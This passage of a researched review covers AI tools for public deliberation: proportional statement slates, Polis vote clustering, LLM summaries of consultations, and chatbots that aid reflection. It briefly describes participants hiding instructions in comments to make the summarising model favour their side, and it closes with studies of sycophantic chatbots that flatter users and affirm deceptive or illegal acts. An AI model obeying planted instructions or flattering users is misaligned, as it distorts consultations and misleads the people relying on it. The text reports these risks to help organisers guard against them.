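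*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen these human and relational elements. The critic Volpe also objects to the Habermas Machine's name, arguing that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. This objection bears more on whether a generated consensus is legitimate than on whether the machine can produce one.

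### From five people to a thousand

All of these results come from groups of up to five people, small enough that a human mediator can still compete with AI. A thousand opinions could technically be put into one prompt, because the amount of text that the best models can take in grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But Tessler and colleagues worry that optimising for endorsement in a crowd would produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether such a statement reflected real opinions or invented ones.

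They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage and see where their own view was left out.

The proposal still needs testing, and it shares a weakness with elections that use constituencies. If each stage simply followed its majority, six people could decide a table's position, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final result, so 216 well-placed people could outvote the other 784. Seating people at random makes that very unlikely, and the machine also does better than simply following majorities. But each stage condenses the one before, so a view held by one person at every table could disappear at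 the first stage. AI summaries of large consultations carry the same risk.

### Several statements instead of one

A committee that has to sign something needs a single statement, but a single statement would hide the public's incompatible views from a minister who wants to know what the country thinks about abortion. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) set out to produce a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

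Ordinary voting theory needs a fixed list of options, so it can't handle the practically unlimited number of possible statements. Fish and colleagues address this with two kinds of request to a language model, which they call queries. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If r equals the number of people in the set, the best statement is the one whose lowest rating is highest. If r is 1, only the highest rating matters, so the best statement may be one that a single person loves and the rest dislike.

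Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation (BJR). With n people and k statements, a slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to assign n/k people to each statement (rounding up or down) such that no group of people, no possible statement and no rating θ meet all of these conditions:

- the group has at least n/k members;
- every member would rate the possible statement at θ or higher;
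- every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and there is one that all its members would rate θ or higher, they must not all be assigned statements they rate below θ. The standard is demanding because that alternative can be any statement somebody could write. It is also lenient, because only one member of the group needs to rate their assigned statement θ or higher. Fish and colleagues show that a stricter rule, which would forbid any case where all the members of such a group prefer another statement to the ones they were assigned, can be impossible to satisfy.

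The word "balanced" refers to the equal shares. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), the successor to the 2023 work, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side leaves nobody out, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. Equal shares prevent this because the nine must get nine tenths of the space.

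### The greedy algorithm on twelve people

A greedy algorithm makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. This one requests the statement that maximises the n/k-th highest rating, assigns it to the n/k people who rate it highest, removes those people, and repeats until nobody is left.

Suppose that twelve residents are arguing about whether to close their high street to cars, and the council wants a slate of three statements. Each statement should speak for four people. To keep the example short, imagine that only four statements are possible. Residents rate them from 0 to 6:

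| Residents | Close it all week | Close it at weekends | Keep it open | Make it pleasant for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In round one, the algorithm compares each statement's fourth-highest rating, which is 6 for closing the street all week, 4 for closing it on weekends, 5 for keeping it open and 3 for making it pleasant. It picks "all week" and assigns it to residents 1 to 4. An arbitrary tie-break leaves out resident 5.

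Among the eight remaining people, the fourth-highest ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 3, so the algorithm picks "keep it open" for residents 9 to 12. Among the last four, the fourth-highest ratings are 3, 4, 0 and 3, so it picks "weekends".

The slate shows a council that two thirds of these residents want some restriction but disagree about how much, and one third want none. On average, residents rate their assigned statement 5.25. A system looking for a single statement would do worse here. "Weekends" has the highest average rating, at 3.6, and "make it pleasant for everyone" has the highest minimum rating but gives the council no useful information.

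Resident 5 can object to being given "weekends" (4) when "all week" (6) was also on the slate. BJR doesn't help because it only protects groups of four or more, and no other resident is in the same position.

The algorithm always satisfies BJR, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that some large group could have agreed on a statement at level θ, but every member got a statement they rated lower. Just before the algorithm removed the first member, the whole group was still there, so it could have found a statement that at least n/k people rated θ or higher. The algorithm picks the best statement available, so everyone it removed in that round must have rated the chosen statement at least θ. That includes the first member, which contradicts the assumption.

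### A pilot on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the method on the topic of abortion in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to match the country by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated five example statements. The language model GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for people who already roughly agreed, but bad at finding such people. The researchers therefore used conventional clustering software to find groups with similar views, and used GPT-4o only to write the statements.

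Its predictions of ratings were decent, with an average error of 0.93 on a seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Of the five statements in the resulting slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that people's ratings of their assigned statements were as high as possible overall. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels. Only one person rated their assigned statement below "well", the midpoint.

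GPT-4o did nearly as well without the algorithm. The researchers gave the model all 100 responses in a single prompt and asked for five statements. GPT-4o's slate got an average rating of 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the algorithm's, and 78 people rated GPT-4o's slate in the top two levels.

The algorithm had a larger advantage when the researchers used the statements on each slate to look for groups that the other slate had neglected. The largest such group had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single prompt's. A violation of BJR would take 20 members, so neither slate came close to one, though the test covered only a handful of possible statements. An organiser who just wants a good slate on a familiar topic could probably get one from a single prompt. The reason to use the algorithm instead is that it comes with a guarantee, so it matters whether that guarantee holds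 when a real model answers the queries.

### What survives when the model makes mistakes

The original proof assumes that the model can cover all participants in a single query. Fish and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about people's preferences, a process whose generative queries each cover only an eighth of the participants needs at least (2/k)·e^(n/12k) such queries for n participants and a slate of k statements. For a slate of ten statements, the minimum is about 830 queries with 1,000 people and about 3 × 10³⁵ with 10,000.

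Real opinions have more structure than this worst case assumes. For example, people who are economically left-wing tend to like the same statements. With enough structure, the process can use a random sample whose size does not grow with the number of participants and still satisfy BJR with high probability. This is reassuring for a national consultation, but the required sample can be too large for the result to be of much use to a town. If opinions vary along three dimensions, producing a slate of five statements with a one-in-a-million chance of failure requires a sample of roughly 12,000 people times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

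Mistakes in the answers themselves are more serious, and the original proof did not allow for them. Boehmer and colleagues describe the mistakes with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- γ is the fraction of the possible supporters that the model's statement attracts, compared with the best statement there is.
- δ is how many rating levels lower those supporters may rate it.
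- μ is the fraction of the permitted length that the model really explores. GPT-4o often writes less than the limit allows.

They also limit the slate's total word count instead of fixing the number of statements, so a larger group can get a longer statement or several short ones.

If the predicted ratings are exact and the model only misses some supporters, a simple version of the algorithm keeps a weaker guarantee, in which a neglected group has to be 1/γ times larger before the guarantee applies to it. If the predicted ratings can be wrong, the simple version guarantees nothing. The model may write a statement that people would rate 5, but the predicted ratings may be 4. The algorithm then finds no supporters at level 5 and lowers its standard to 4, where the same thing can happen again. In the worst case, everybody gets a statement they rate at the bottom of the scale.

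A slower version avoids this by also asking for statements at higher levels and at every length. It guarantees a weaker form of BJR, in which a neglected group counts only if it is 1/(γμ) times larger than before and its members are more than 2β + δ levels worse off than they could have been.

These concessions can weaken the guarantee so that it rules out gross neglect but permits a lot of milder unfairness. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 people could normally claim a statement, and ratings use a six-level scale. If the predictions are never wrong by more than one level, δ is also 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8, the group needs 32 members instead of 20, and they must be more than three levels worse off. That happens only if all 32 would rate some possible statement 6 but got one they rate 1 or 2, or if all 32 would rate it at least 5 but got one they rate 1.

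Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm relying on such queries can guarantee better than 2β + δ, so recovering the lost rating levels requires a better model. A given model's β is also hard to determine, because it has to cover the worst error for any person and any statement. The 0.93 in the abortion pilot was an average, so some errors were larger. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the algorithm did much better than the theorem's worst case, which suggests that typical results will be better too.

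### Tests on reviews and city comments

Boehmer and colleagues built their process into a program, PROSE, that takes only people's text and a word limit as input. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The limits were tight, at 160 words for each set of reviews and 164 for the Bowling Green comments.

PROSE had the highest average rating on all four datasets, between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. Of its 16 comparisons with simpler methods, 14 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements the researchers sampled revealed a BJR violation in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

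However, GPT-4o rated all of these slates, not people. It used a slower procedure than the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be evaluated by its own method. Both procedures estimate the same preferences, but their results correlated only weakly, so at least one of them must be inaccurate. On the obesity-drug reviews, GPT-4o's slates even scored higher when it wrote them without seeing the reviews than when it saw them (3.15 against 2.75). That could mean that GPT-4o could already predict what patients say about the drug, or that the ratings are biased towards what it would have written anyway. The abortion pilot is better evidence because people did the rating.

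Participants could also cheat by hiding an instruction in a comment that tells the model to favour their side. Fish and colleagues therefore advise organisers of important votes to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements along with the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no BJR violation involving those statements. This check uses real votes, so it works however badly the model has performed. However, it can't detect a violation involving a statement that no participant wrote, and it requires people to read many of one another's comments, which is much of the work that organisers hoped to save.

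## How does AI turn thousands of comments into a report, and what gets lost?

Most public consultations end with a report rather than a statement for everyone to sign, and officials usually read the report instead of the comments. Software can synthesize opinions from people's votes, as Polis does, or from the text of their comments, as LLMs do. Votes leave out people's reasons, while text summaries include reasons but make it hard to check whose the model dropped.

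### From votes to a map

Activists, journalists and governments have used the open-source platform Polis since 2012. An organiser posts a question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can add their own statements, which are limited to 140 characters according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page.

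Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

1. It builds a table, the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
2. It fills the gaps. Each missing vote gets the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. If 80 people agreed and 20 disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.6. The software leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
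3. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. If residents who want bike lanes also tend to want buses and oppose car parks, one direction can stand for all three. Each participant becomes a point on a map.
4. It corrects for the filled gaps, which pull people with few votes towards the middle. The software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is how many of them the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out.
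5. It sorts the points into between two and five groups with k-means clustering, which looks for groups whose members lie close to a common centre. It tries each number of groups and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

The second step involves a lot of guessing. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large conversation can have thousands of statements and most participants vote on fewer than 100, so over 90% of the vote table may be missing. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that PCA is not meant for yes-or-no data, and lists finding a map and a grouping that represent participants fairly as one of the field's unsolved problems.

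### The consensus score

Polis uses the groups to find statements with support on all sides. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement, and it multiplies the estimates together:

score = ∏ (1 + agrees)/(2 + votes), taken over all groups

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anybody has voted. Suppose that a conversation has a group of 100 people and a group of 50, and that everyone votes on two statements:

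| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 50 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bypass | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.89 × 0.21 = 0.19 |
| Repair the pavements | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

The bypass has more supporters, but the pavements score nearly twice as high. Bridging means ranking content this way, by its support across groups that usually disagree rather than by its total support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page describes the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, since even one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. The page also warns that the score can vary a lot with how the software divides participants into groups.

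Oddly, the score can also be higher when most of the larger group doesn't support a statement than when majorities of both groups do, even if total support is the same. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If 60% of each group agrees, the product of the two approval rates is 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). If all 30 people in the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 do, the product rises to 0.43. Multiplying the rates amounts to counting pairs of supporters from different groups, and for a fixed total number of supporters, there are more such pairs when each group supplies the same number. Remesh, the similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate instead of the product, so it would score the statement higher when 60% of each group agrees.

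Blair and colleagues object more to relying on a single division into groups. A town may divide one way over policing and another way over housing, and a single grouping can hide the second division. To score a statement, they propose taking each other statement in turn, splitting people into those who approved it and those who didn't, and averaging the score over all of these splits. On data from French presidential elections and from Polis, their scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

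Participants may notice the difference between methods. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

### What shapes the groups

A Polis report usually leads with its opinion groups, and journalists tend to report the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff studied 119 conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements, and found that the number depends partly on the software. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number, 85 had two groups, the fewest that the software's selection step can return. A report of two groups therefore doesn't show that the public is polarised, because the software would also divide a population spread evenly across the opinion map into at least two groups.

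The final groups also depend on the order in which votes arrived, because Polis saves computing time by starting each update from the previous one. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't think the new numbers are more correct. But a statement with 70% support in every group has a consensus score of 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four, so an arbitrary choice can halve the score.

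Polis also decides which statements people see. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to

[a · (1 − p) · (1 + E) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

where a and p are its estimated rates of agreement and passing, E measures how well it separates people on the map, and S is how many votes it has. The last factor gives new statements a chance. The first factor favours agreeable ones. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everybody opposed, if E is the same. This spares people from voting on unpopular ideas, but it also makes a conversation look more harmonious than it might otherwise. (Because of a bug, the software ignored these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, and showed statements with equal probability.)

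Organisers remove statements too. They rejected about 45% of submitted statements, though a few large conversations account for much of this and the typical rate was lower. Participants aren't told about rejections. Small and colleagues report seeing moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the framing of the question, but Gelauff's data suggest that this isn't the usual reason. When rejected statements had already collected at least ten votes, people had passed on them more often than usual but had not disagreed significantly more, as one would expect if moderators were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant text. This comparison can't include statements that moderators rejected before anyone saw them.

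### What language models add

Polis's automatic report is a list of statements with vote counts. An analyst needed dozens of hours to turn it into something a mayor could use, so Small and colleagues tested whether Claude, Anthropic's LLM, could help. They used a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve the area.

The model could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the researchers summarised the comments in batches and merged the results. The first summaries were vague. From one, readers could learn that a group mostly disagreed with comments "related to the opioid crisis", but not what the group wanted. A newer version could take in 100,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation, and produced a more specific summary, in which one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other wanted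 harsher sentences for drug users.

Models can now take in much more text, so these pilots are mostly of historical interest, but one of their tests is still useful. The researchers had Claude vote on the residents' statements, and its votes were closer to those of the more progressive group. The result comes from one old model and one town, but an organiser could run the same test on any model before using it to write the report.

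Later tools turn this kind of work into a pipeline. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, and Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, differ in detail but follow roughly these steps:

1. The model reads the comments and proposes topics and subtopics.
2. It sorts the comments into topics. Talk to the City also extracts the separate claims in each comment, with a quotation to support each claim.
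3. It groups claims that make the same point, and ordinary code counts them. Where people have voted, the software can use the votes to find agreement.
4. It writes a report on each topic, with quotations or links to the comments behind it.

A comment can lose detail at every step, even when no step is wrong. Suppose a nurse writes, "I gave up my night shifts when the last number 14 bus moved to nine o'clock." The model extracts the claim that evening buses should run later, files it under public transport, and groups it with 200 others. In the report, this becomes "many residents want better public transport." That is true, but it leaves out the bus route, the time, and the effect on the nurse's work, which a transport planner could have used.

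Grouping comments can also hide disagreement. One resident may oppose a housing estate because the site floods, and another because the homes are too expensive. If the report records only that both oppose the estate, a council might drop the plan even though a drier site would have satisfied the first resident and lower rents would have satisfied the second.

### DeliberationBank

The largest test of LLM summaries of public opinion is DeliberationBank, a dataset from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Five of its ten questions are binary, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five are open-ended, such as how to change tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for 3,000 opinions in all. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries, each covering between ten and a few hundred opinions.

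Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six judges for each summary. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each judge also compared the summary with a second one.

These judges had not written any of the opinions in the summary. A low rating for representativeness could therefore mean that the model ignored a view, or that nobody in the sample had expressed it. LLMs wrote all the summaries, so the dataset can't show whether a human analyst would have done better.

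Asking people to judge every summary would be too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model on the ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used this model, DeliberationJudge, to grade summaries by 18 LLMs. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.622, and a tiny open model scored lowest, at 0.550. The scale maps the original ratings of 1 to 5 onto the range 0.25 to 0.75, so these scores correspond to about 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5, and an organiser would gain little by paying for the most expensive model.

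Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't make good use of larger sets. Another possible explanation is that the hundredth opinion on tipping rarely contains a new argument, in which case even a good summarizer's scores would level off.

### Minority views

For two of the questions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked every participant whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. All the models were worse at representing participants who said their view differed. The gap was as large as 0.08 (about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale) for the question on Donald Trump's tariffs, and about 0.02 for the question on how AI had changed people's lives.

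The researchers then looked for a gap on all ten questions, using software to pick out opinions whose meaning was far from the rest. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when they picked opinions at random. Random groups should have a gap of almost zero, so the 34-fold ratio that the researchers emphasise is not very informative. The gap is modest, about 0.3 of a point out of 5, but it appeared in every model and ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040. Since the models differed enormously in size, waiting for better ones may not close it.

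Some of this gap would remain even in a fair summary. If 5% of people hold a view and the summary gives it 5% of the space, those people will still see less of their own reasoning than the majority does. Some of the opinions that are far from the rest are also off-topic. An organiser needs to know whether a minority view got less than its share or disappeared altogether, and an average rating can't show this. The proportional slates in the previous section are one way to guarantee a share.

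### The order of comments

To test whether the order of comments affects an LLM's summary, Zhu and colleagues gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked how well the summaries represented the comments at each position. The scores varied with no consistent pattern, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias. This result doesn't support the warning, made in the paper's own summary and repeated in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), that LLMs are sensitive to the order in which they receive comments.

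The test would have detected a model that consistently ignored the middle of a list, but not one that wrote a different summary each time someone shuffled the comments, as long as it favoured no part of the list on average. Organisers can check for this second problem by running the same comments through the model in several random orders. If a theme appears in only some of the reports, a person needs to decide whether to include it.

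### Personal experience

A newer benchmark suggests models also favour certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that LLMs wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Of the claims in the LLMs' comments, 60% were procedural and only 0.8% drew on experience. In the public's comments, 16% of claims were procedural. The paper argues that a summariser with the same tendency would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said", which the agency already knew.

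That last step is an inference, because the models in this test had to generate concerns themselves. A model given the nurse's comment may well keep the detail about the bus. Still, an organiser should check especially for lost experiences, because officials are less able to supply these themselves than any other part of a consultation.

### Links to the original comments

Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that governments should hold AI listening to a higher standard. Under that standard, a report should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and connect clearly to a decision. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. Most proposals for better synthesis try to meet at least one of these requirements.

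Links to the original comments are the simplest safeguard. Small and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an LLM should cite specific comments for each claim and show how people voted on them. A reader can then catch an invented claim, or a quotation that means something else in context. Links can't reveal omissions, though, because no claim links to a comment the model left out.

To find omissions, an organiser has to start from the comments. Small and colleagues proposed asking an LLM how well the summary represents each comment, then showing a human editor the comments with the lowest scores. DeliberationBank offers some evidence on this idea, since its judges did much the same task. Zhu and colleagues gave LLMs the same opinions and summaries as the human judges, and the models' ratings of representativeness correlated with people's at only about 0.30 to 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement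 and 0 no relationship). Correlations on the other qualities never exceeded 0.4. DeliberationJudge did better, at about 0.5 for representativeness. No judge could reach 1, because two people with the same opinion can rate a summary differently. But an editor who relied on an ordinary LLM's scores would miss many of the comments that most needed attention.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points to the same weakness in medicine. It tested whether an LLM judge could spot information missing from AI-written clinical notes. The judge's instructions said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the judge's score to 0.556, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same judge scored 0.89 on content that was present in the notes. Public comments are not medical records, but the result is a reason not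 to treat a clean automated audit as proof that nothing is missing.

A more cautious approach is to select comments rather than rewrite them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies algorithms that choose a small set of real comments to represent everyone. The council would then see the nurse's sentence exactly as written or not at all. This method can't misquote anybody, but a handful of comments leaves out most of the detail, and some may repeat each other.

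### Corrections from participants

Small and colleagues also planned to show participants short summaries and ask for corrections, but they did not test this. Each summary would cover one group's view of one topic, so that people would not have to read the whole report. The best evidence on this comes from the Habermas Machine, whose participants preferred the statements it revised after their criticism. But those participants were in groups of five, and the researchers had recruited them for the whole session.

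Most people in a public consultation would not return to make corrections. Gelauff found that only about 8.5% of Polis participants came back for a second session. The true figure may be higher, since Polis often can't recognise people who return, but an organiser should expect corrections from a small and unusually keen minority. It might be better to invite a random sample of participants and pay them for their time. The organiser could also start by asking people whose comments scored badly in the automated check.

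### Audits by human readers

An audit compares the AI's report with one people produced from the same comments. In the 2023 pilots, the researchers did this informally and found that Claude's summaries agreed with their own manual analysis. This is weak evidence because they knew what Claude had written and had no fixed standard for agreement. In a better audit, readers would list the themes before seeing the AI's report.

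An audit would not require reading every comment. If 1% of comments express some view, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). One person could read that many short comments in about two hours. For a view expressed in one comment out of a thousand, the chance falls to 26%, so a sample of this size would usually miss it.

Human readers also miss things, and two analysts will often sort the same comments differently. An organiser could have two people read the sample independently and check how much they disagree before treating their differences with the AI as its errors. If the report omits a theme that both readers found, the organiser can search all the comments for it and add it. The readers should also look for instructions to the AI that someone has planted in the comments.

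## Does AI help people discuss and reflect better?

Summarising hasty opinions accurately doesn't make them any less hasty, so some researchers use AI earlier, to help people think before a discussion or to improve what they say to one another during it. Both approaches have had modest success in randomised experiments. But a chatbot that can help people examine their views can also flatter them or talk them into something.

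### Seven minutes with a chatbot

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone first read a neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, members of some groups each talked to a chatbot about their view, members of others wrote about theirs alone by answering three questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI.

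The researchers instructed the chatbot to help people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might think. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step. They told it not to offer praise or criticism, or try to make people less extreme. If someone asked for a fact, the chatbot suggested a search instead of answering.

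By the researchers' measure, the chatbot groups had better discussions than the groups that watched the video (d = 0.31) and the groups that wrote (d = 0.27). Writing alone made no detectable difference. Here d is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

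Li and colleagues describe two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition because of privacy and still opposed it at the end. One wrote alone and noted that the technology could help find criminals and missing people, but didn't mention this in the paper's excerpts from the group discussion. The other talked with a chatbot, which asked how someone who put public safety first would think about privacy. That person later told the group about these uses while still arguing against the technology. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases were.

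The gain was largest in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38 compared with the video). The 88 groups without opposing views showed almost no gain, perhaps because understanding the other side helps little when nobody in the group holds that view. This difference is less certain than the main result. The margin of error for the 88 groups includes the gain seen in the other groups, and three quarters of the 88 were discussing public broadcasting, so the topic could explain the difference.

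Groups without opposing views also became more extreme as they talked, whether or not their members had used the chatbot. An organiser would be unwise to rely on a chatbot to make up for a lack of opposing views in a group.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Li and colleagues scored the discussions using an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that political scientists published in 2003. An LLM read each message along with the conversation before it, discarded irrelevant messages, and scored the rest on seven dimensions. Each message's scores were added up, and a group's score was the average of these totals. To check the LLM, panels of three people scored a small sample of the same messages.

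| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score | Correlation with human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it | 0.57 |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives two complete reasons | 0.74 |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good | 0.31 |
| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: a positive remark | 0.05 |
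| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative remarks | 2: a positive remark | 0.61 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: values them | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: seeks agreement on the issue | 0.63 |

The chatbot groups averaged 0.23 points more per relevant message than the video groups, on an index that goes up to about 15. That is roughly one extra point for every four messages, as if one of the four had given a complete reason instead of a partial one. It isn't clear which dimension of the index improved, because none differed reliably between the chatbot and video groups.

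An LLM's score for a single message is not very reliable. The model's totals correlated with the human panel's at 0.70, but the two totals matched only 15% of the time. The correlation of 0.05 for respect understates their agreement, because nearly every message gets the middle score, which leaves little variation to correlate. Averaging over a whole discussion cancels much of the random error, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the groups similarly (a correlation of 0.88).

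But averaging does not cancel errors that favour one condition. Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, as both the chatbot and the judge. If participants picked up Gemma's style of argument, and Gemma rates that style highly, the chatbot groups would score better without discussing any better. The human panels scored only 108 messages, too few to tell whether people would see the same improvement. The discussions averaged 27 short messages each, so paying people to score all of them would be affordable.

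The index also favours a particular way of talking. Under the scoring rules, a reason that is only an illustration earns at most 1 out of 3 for justification, so the nurse who gave up night shifts when the last bus moved to nine o'clock would score badly. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, therefore also measure storytelling and emotion. They tested several open models and applied the best to 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. They found that LLMs could reliably detect storytelling and emotion too. Public speakers were mostly civil and rational, while other users joked more, expressed more anger and more often replied directly to one another. An index that counts only civility and rationality would therefore favour people who already have a public audience.

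### Socratic questions

People who reason alone tend to collect arguments for what they already think. This may be why the writers in Li and colleagues' study ended up with slightly more extreme views than the people who watched the video (d = 0.14). Many writers also admitted gaps in their knowledge, but those who did had no better discussions afterwards.

Enríquez's *Beyond argumentation* (2025) found in two experiments with 5,000 participants that people with extreme views became more moderate after a chatbot asked them for arguments supporting their own position. On a proposal to regulate guns on mental-health grounds, they became more moderate than similar people who did a reflective writing exercise or had an AI correct their grammar. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, they also gave more to causes across party lines. The transcripts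 suggest that people moderated because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved.

More moderate views are not necessarily better. Someone with good reasons for an extreme position may think hard about it and keep it, as both opponents of facial recognition did. For a citizens' assembly, the quality of the later discussion is a more relevant measure than how far people move towards the centre.

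### Help during the discussion

AI can also intervene while people are talking. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment that paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early LLM, offered one person alternative wordings before a message was sent. One version restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to disagree, and one was more polite. People could send any of these, edit them, or keep their original, and they accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

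The suggestions mainly benefited the partners of the people who received them. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. Their willingness to respect their opponents in general was also 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points higher when the conversation ran its full length. Neither side's views on guns changed any more than in ordinary conversations. The result is encouraging, but partners who felt understood may have been responding to sentences that GPT-3 wrote and the sender only clicked on.

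Less intrusive tools determine what people see or when they speak. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 trial on the participation platform adhocracy+, in which software recommended comments to users. Participation rose, and users had a higher opinion of the discussion without feeling less in control. In another experiment, people felt better represented when they read comments similar to their own views first and opposing ones later.

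Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform runs a timed agenda and automatically gives participants turns to speak, so that confident people can't take over. Enríquez and colleagues present this as a way to give people an equal voice, but cite no measurement of the effect of turn-taking by itself. Turn-taking is still easy to adopt, because it needs a queue and a clock rather than a language model.

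### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. A participant who prepared for an assembly with a sycophantic chatbot might arrive more certain of their views without being better informed.

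*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare, with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Yet participants considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

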